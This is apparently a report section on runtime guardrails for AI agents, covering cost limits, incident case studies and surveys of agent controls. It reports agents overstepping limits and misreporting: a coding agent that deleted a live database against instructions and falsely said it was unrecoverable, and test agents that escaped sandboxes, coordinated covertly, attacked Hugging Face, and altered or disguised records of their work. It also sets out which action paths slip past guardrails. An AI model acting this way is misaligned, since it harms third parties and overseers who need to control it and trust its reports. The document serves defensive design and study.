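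In an invented example, each step costs the shop 3p and an ordinary complaint takes eight steps, or 24p. One complaint in 200 sends the agent into a loop of 1,000 steps, which costs £30 and raises the average to about 39p. A limit of 40 steps lowers the average to about 24.5p, and counting the steps to enforce it costs almost nothing.

A check for repeated actions and a limit on each task can both stop useful work. The first may stop an agent that has good reason to ask every hour whether a parcel has arrived, and it may miss a loop in which the agent slightly rewords each search. Stopping at the wrong moment is a bigger risk. If the agent reaches its limit after paying a refund but before recording it, the next attempt may pay again. A limit on each task also doesn't prevent an agent from running 10,000 cheap but pointless tasks, so a daily limit is needed as well.

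Shamsujjoha and colleagues say that guardrails can keep an agent out of endless loops, but they give no measurements, and there seems to be no published test of how much money these guardrails save. Goel and Gurevych's privacy test suggests that step limits can also stop agents before they finish their tasks. They ran two agents in live apps with a limit of 20 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a message or other result in 14 of 50 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10, and many of the other runs hit the limit first. Agents finished more tasks when the limit was 50 steps.

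The shop has to weigh any savings against the cost of its other guardrails. If a judge model costs 0.5p per check and reviews all eight steps, it adds 4p to every complaint, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. It also adds 12 seconds if each check takes 1.5 seconds, as AgentTrust's rules and judge typically did. Checking only the refund would add 0.5p and 1.5 seconds. A cheap first check that passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one can reduce the bill further, as Anthropic's probe did for harmful content.

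### Conflicts between the qualities

Fairness and privacy conflict at the loan bank. The bank needs to know each applicant's ethnicity to compare approval rates between groups, so it could not measure any gap if a privacy guardrail removed ethnicity from every file. The bank could keep this data in a separate system that the agent cannot read, and release only group totals.

Qi and colleagues note that better memory can make an agent more effective but increases the risk to privacy. Logs help the shop find out why a refund went wrong, but they also contain everything customers wrote, so the shop may need to redact them. If an outside company runs an accuracy check, it receives the customer's records.

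Because of these conflicts, the order in which a team adds guardrails matters. Narrow permissions and spending limits are cheap and need no personal data beyond what the agent's task already uses, so they are a sensible place to start. Filters and judge models cost more and make more mistakes, so there is reason to reserve them for the messages and actions where a mistake by the agent would do the most harm.

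| Quality | What a runtime check can detect | What needs another remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claims that the sources do not support | Wrong or outdated sources; someone has to maintain them |
| Privacy | Identifiers; with enough context, a fact going to the wrong recipient | Norms about who may know what; limits on the data the agent receives |
| Security | Some planted instructions; any action outside the agent's permissions | Misuse within those permissions; careful design of access |
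| Fairness | A decision that changes when only the name changes | Gaps between groups; comparison of many decisions, and retraining of biased filters |
| Intellectual property | Long passages that match known works | Ownership, licences and the right to train on a text |
| Cost | Spending over a limit; repeated steps | Whether the task was worth doing; daily budgets and cheaper designs |
| Performance | A task that takes too long | Delay from the guardrails themselves; fewer or faster checks |

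## Incidents and studies of agents in use

Most of the tests described so far used cases that researchers wrote or picked. Incident reports describe failures that nobody planned, and studies of working software show which checks developers have built. The incident reports vary in reliability, because some come from tribunals that hear both sides and others from companies that investigate their own agents and can decide what to publish.

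### Wrong advice from an airline

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the fares, but according to the linked page, people could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

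In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for what a chatbot told customers. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

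The chatbot failed on accuracy, an external quality. A check that compared its answer with the page it linked to could have caught the contradiction before Moffatt bought a ticket. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not establish what checks the airline had, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have followed a script. In that case, Air Canada needed to correct one sentence, not add a runtime guardrail. The decision is good evidence of who pays for wrong advice, but it provides little evidence of how often language models give such advice.

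### Sexualised images on X

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating X over reports that people were using the Grok chatbot account on the platform to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service, took proper steps to keep illegal intimate images from UK users, and removed illegal content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

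The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok and were posted between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images it examined showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. These figures support the reports but do not show what share of the images were illegal, because a swimsuit photograph would count as minimal attire, a Google model estimated the ages, and the researchers could not tell from a picture whether its subject had agreed.

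One check could have read the request together with the uploaded photograph and refused to undress a real person, and another could have inspected the finished image before the account posted it. People outside the company can't easily tell whether a check was missing or had a high miss rate. The study reported no apparent guardrails against content usable for propaganda, but it based this on the many politicians and other public figures in the images, not on any inspection of Grok's software.

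The investigation was still open when Ofcom (2026) published an update in October 2026, so the case is not an established breach of the law. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom also warned X that week about how it handles illegal hate and terrorist content on its platform. That warning was not about what Grok generates.

### A deleted database

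In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent also told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

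This case combined an action beyond the agent's authority, an irreversible step without confirmation, and a false report. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, and the software still let the agent run the command. If the agent had only had access to a copy of the database, it could have ignored the instruction without destroying anything that mattered. The account rests on Lemkin's posts and the company's acknowledgement, which agree that the deletion happened but are weaker evidence of why the agent did it.

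### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

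OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left messages for one another in an internal service for installing software and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

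Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack another company, so the attack was unintended behaviour. For Hugging Face, it was a failure of security and privacy. Several checks were missing or did not work.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox let them use |
| Production safeguards, such as standing instructions and safety classifiers | OpenAI did not apply them to these tests |
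| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests |
| Staff response | A team noticed the messages and some internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious they were |

Separate layers failed together because OpenAI had decided to run its tests with fewer safeguards than its products. Fuller versions of the Swiss cheese model allow for shared causes like this. The warnings in May gave people a chance to make up for the missing software safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

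OpenAI later tested what its missing safeguards might have done. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are useful evidence for both layers, but OpenAI ran the tests knowing what had happened, and it had used that knowledge to improve its monitor for the investigation. Its summary gives no false-alarm rate, and staff might not have read a real alert among thousands of false ones. Even if they had read it, they might not have acted in time, as happened with the warnings in May.

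Impossible tasks also contributed to the incident. Before it, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents that mainly drove the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. A limit on effort, which a shop might set to control its bills, could therefore also improve safety by making an agent with an impossible task stop before it tried something worse.

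Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some recognised that it was outside their task but took part anyway, while others refused. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code but went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board.

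The agents also looked for ways to alter the record of their own work, and they disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR assessed. METR describes all of these instances as small in scale. A guardrail or auditor that reads only the agent's own account could still miss such actions, which is a good reason to keep a second log that the agent cannot change.

### Guardrails before release

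The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that no customer was using. The first signs of the same behaviour appeared in May, during training. The UK institute's tests, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, also took place outside any product. A team that adds guardrails only at launch would have had none in place in these cases.

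Testers have a reason to remove some safeguards. If a filter blocks every question about attacking software, the test shows little about what the model can do. But a network block, separate credentials or a monitor that can stop the run would not distort the results in this way, so testers can switch off the filters whose effect they want to exclude and keep the limits on what the agent can reach.

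OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training and evaluation runs in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default interrupts some research but means fewer real problems are missed, and the interruptions are easier to accept when no customer is waiting for an answer.

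If the shop tests its refund agent on 500 invented complaints while the agent is connected to the real payment account, the agent may pay 500 real refunds. The shop should connect the agent to a simulated payment service until testing is over. Replit's separation of development and live databases follows the same principle.

The break-in shows that guardrails also have to protect people and organisations that don't use the agent. Moffatt was a customer of the company whose chatbot misled them, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and could not have accepted or refused its risks, or reduced them by using the agent more carefully.

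### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports usually omit the total number of cases handled, so readers can't work out an error rate from them. A shop with three known bad refunds could be careless if it has paid 300 refunds in all, or excellent if it has paid 300,000. The tribunal in Moffatt's case had no reason to find out how many other passengers had received the same wrong advice, or how many had received correct advice.

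According to the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. But many of those agents had impossible tasks, and all of them worked with reduced safeguards, so this share is not a useful guide to agents in ordinary use.

The public also hears about only some incidents. Moffatt kept a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months and brought a claim over a few hundred dollars, when other passengers might have given up. The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim detected it and published a notice before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. An attack on a less watchful company might have stayed unknown for longer.

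Investigators who work with a company depend on its cooperation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Its investigation covered the attack, not the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's later repairs or the claims in OpenAI's own report. To get through more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

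The cause of an incident can remain uncertain even when the events are clear. Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many already had a form of the answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Keeping answers off the internet might help if the agents were looking for answers, but if they were trying to understand the scorer, it would help more to give them a legitimate way to report that a task is impossible.

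According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents took steps to deceive people. It also wants them to try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower first investigations could provide the basic facts sooner. None of the other cases described here has been investigated on that scale.

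A guardrail that works rarely produces an incident report. If the shop's payment check stops a £400 refund for a £40 kettle, the result is one line in a log. A collection of incidents therefore contains many guardrail failures and almost no successes. Designers can use it to see which checks were missing, but they would greatly underestimate how much guardrails help if they relied on it for that.

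### Controls in 157 open-source projects

Studies of software avoid part of this problem because researchers choose projects whether or not something has gone wrong. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They searched for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", added projects from curated lists, and kept those with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Each project had to use a language model, contain something a user could run, and let the model take actions, such as editing files or calling tools. Nearly half of the 157 were coding assistants or other tools that automate software work.

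Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, which controls limited it, what the developers tested, and which combinations of features could lead to harm. They had to base every label on something in the project's files. The researchers used language models to help find material and checked the results by hand. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often reviewers agreed independently, so it is hard to know whether others would reproduce the labels.

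Approval controls, which require explicit permission before a powerful action, were the most common. The table shows what share of the projects with the matching kind of access had each control.

| Control | Projects that had it |
|---|---|
| Approval, where the agent can send data or requests outside | 143 of 156 (92%) |
| Rules on which plug-ins and tool servers the agent may use | 105 of 144 (73%) |
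| Limits on websites and browser data | 87 of 119 (73%) |
| Sandboxing, where the agent can read or write files | 107 of 153 (70%) |
| Protection of passwords and keys | 99 of 155 (64%) |

Most projects (137, or 87%) had ordinary software tests, and 95 (61%) had security or safety tests, but only 8 (5%) tested how the agent handled planted instructions or similar attacks. The researchers identified 45 projects in which untrusted text could lead to a sensitive action, and 44 of these had no such test. The true number of exposed projects may be higher, since 119 projects let the agent use a browser and any web page can contain planted text.

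Dai and colleagues also found that 152 projects gave agents several routes to similar powers. For example, an agent might need permission to run a command when a person is at the keyboard, but not when it runs automatically overnight. The figure counts projects where a route could be unprotected, and the researchers describe all their risk findings as candidates for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

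They recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects rather than to one route to it. The shop's £200 refund limit belongs in the payment service, where it applies to customer chats, overnight jobs and any tool the shop adds later. They also recommend a test for each powerful route that fails if somebody removes the control, so that a developer who accidentally deleted the refund limit would find out before customers did.

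The counts show that a control exists in the code, not that it works or that users leave it on. The sample leaves out commercial agents whose code is private and would miss protections that a model's supplier applies on its own servers. Popular projects may have better controls than small ones.

### Which actions a control can check

Suppose the shop's agent can run short programs as well as call tools. It could pay a refund by calling the payment tool, by running a script that contacts the payment service directly, or by scheduling a job that pays the money tonight. A check on tool calls would catch only the first.

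*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and shows which of them a control can check from each place where developers usually put one. These places include a gateway, which is a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and handles access to files and the network.

| Position of the control | Paths it can check | What it can read |
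|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls over the web | 1 | The full content of each call |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and it blocks a fourth | The full content of each call |
| Permission checks in the agent's own software | 5 | The tool, its inputs and the session |
| Kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and the history of running programs |

For a few other paths, coverage depends on how the developer connects the parts. Five of the 15 paths escape controls at every position except the kernel, and whether a kernel control covers one of these, scheduled jobs, depends on its settings. The kernel position covers far more paths than the others, but a control there cannot distinguish a refund from an order lookup if both appear only as traffic to the same address. Among the products Toyoda and colleagues classified, gateways were the largest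 group, and few products worked at the kernel.

The researchers also ran controls from several sources, including Microsoft's agent governance toolkit. They had the agent software repeat a fixed set of 15 actions, with no language model involved, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. They compared its record with the control's log and classed each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by another mechanism. Before each run, the control had to block one forbidden action to show that it was switched on.

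With permission checks in the agent's software and a gateway in front, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, such as writing a file or opening a network connection directly, went ahead unchecked. ActPlane, the kernel control, checked all of those eight actions except one network message, but missed all seven tool calls. On these figures, the two approaches together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers did not test that combination.

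A kernel control can in principle check tool calls, but ActPlane's result also shows that a product can fall far short of this. Only a test on the working system revealed the gap. A buyer who accepted that "the kernel sees everything" would have been wrong about half of the actions in this test.

The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the figures for the rest come from analysis. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths with help from AI models, and they classified most products from documents and code without running them. They measured coverage without assessing whether the controls made correct decisions, so a control that checked every refund and approved them all would get a perfect score.

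The number of paths does not measure risk either. If the kettle shop's agent cannot run programs or schedule jobs, many of the 15 paths do not exist, and a check inside the payment service may cover every way of moving money. A coding agent needs most of those abilities to be useful, so for that kind of agent the study gives a strong reason to ask a supplier which actions never reach its guardrail.

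In the Hugging Face incident, the agents reached the internet through a service that had its own connection for installing software. This resembles one of the five paths that only a kernel control can check, in which the agent contacts a local program that can forward its request. A guardrail that examined only formal tool calls could have approved every call without checking the traffic that went through the service.

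### Reasons, checks and harms

These two studies show what developers build but not why, and there is less research on the reasons. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents. The largest share of the work was on testing and the smallest was on requirements, the stage at which a team would write down why it wants a guardrail or human approval. They also found that controlled experiments were common, while evidence from real engineering work or long-term operation was more limited.

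Users of Anthropic's Claude Research, which sends several agents to search for information, complained that it missed material that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the agents had written poor queries, chosen poor sources or used a faulty tool. They added tracing, a record of each step, which let them find the failures and address their causes. The account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing a success, but it shows a team adding runtime monitoring because of a complaint about accuracy. The architects of Luna, a tax copilot, also gave accuracy a high priority.

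Set beside the incidents, the stated reasons and the controls differ in emphasis.

| Problem | Stated reason | Checks in the 157 projects | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | Accuracy, in the guardrail review and at Luna | Not among the main types of control counted | Air Canada's advice |
| Harmful content | Safety, in the review | Not among the main types of control counted | Grok images, still under investigation |
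| Unauthorised actions | No entry of its own in the review | Approval and sandboxing, both common | Replit's deleted database; Hugging Face |
| Exposed data or credentials | Privacy, in the review and at Luna | Protection of passwords and keys in 64% of the projects that needed it | Hugging Face |
| Instructions from an unauthorised source | Security, in the review | Specific tests in 5% of projects | Agents at Hugging Face acting on one another's orders |

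The academic review discusses content most, while the open-source developers mostly control actions. Much of this difference probably comes from the samples, since many of the review's examples are chatbots, and a coding agent is more likely to delete files than to produce offensive text. Dai and colleagues also aimed to record controls on actions, so a filter for offensive replies could easily fall outside their main groups. Even so, the developers appear to have treated unintended behaviour as a practical problem.

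Human approval is the most common control in the projects, but it could have helped in only some of the incidents. A request for confirmation would probably have saved Lemkin's database, because he was at his computer and had already forbidden changes. It would have been impractical for the Air Canada chatbot, since an employee cannot approve every answer about fares. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked for days through routes that OpenAI did not know existed, so no request for approval would have reached anybody.
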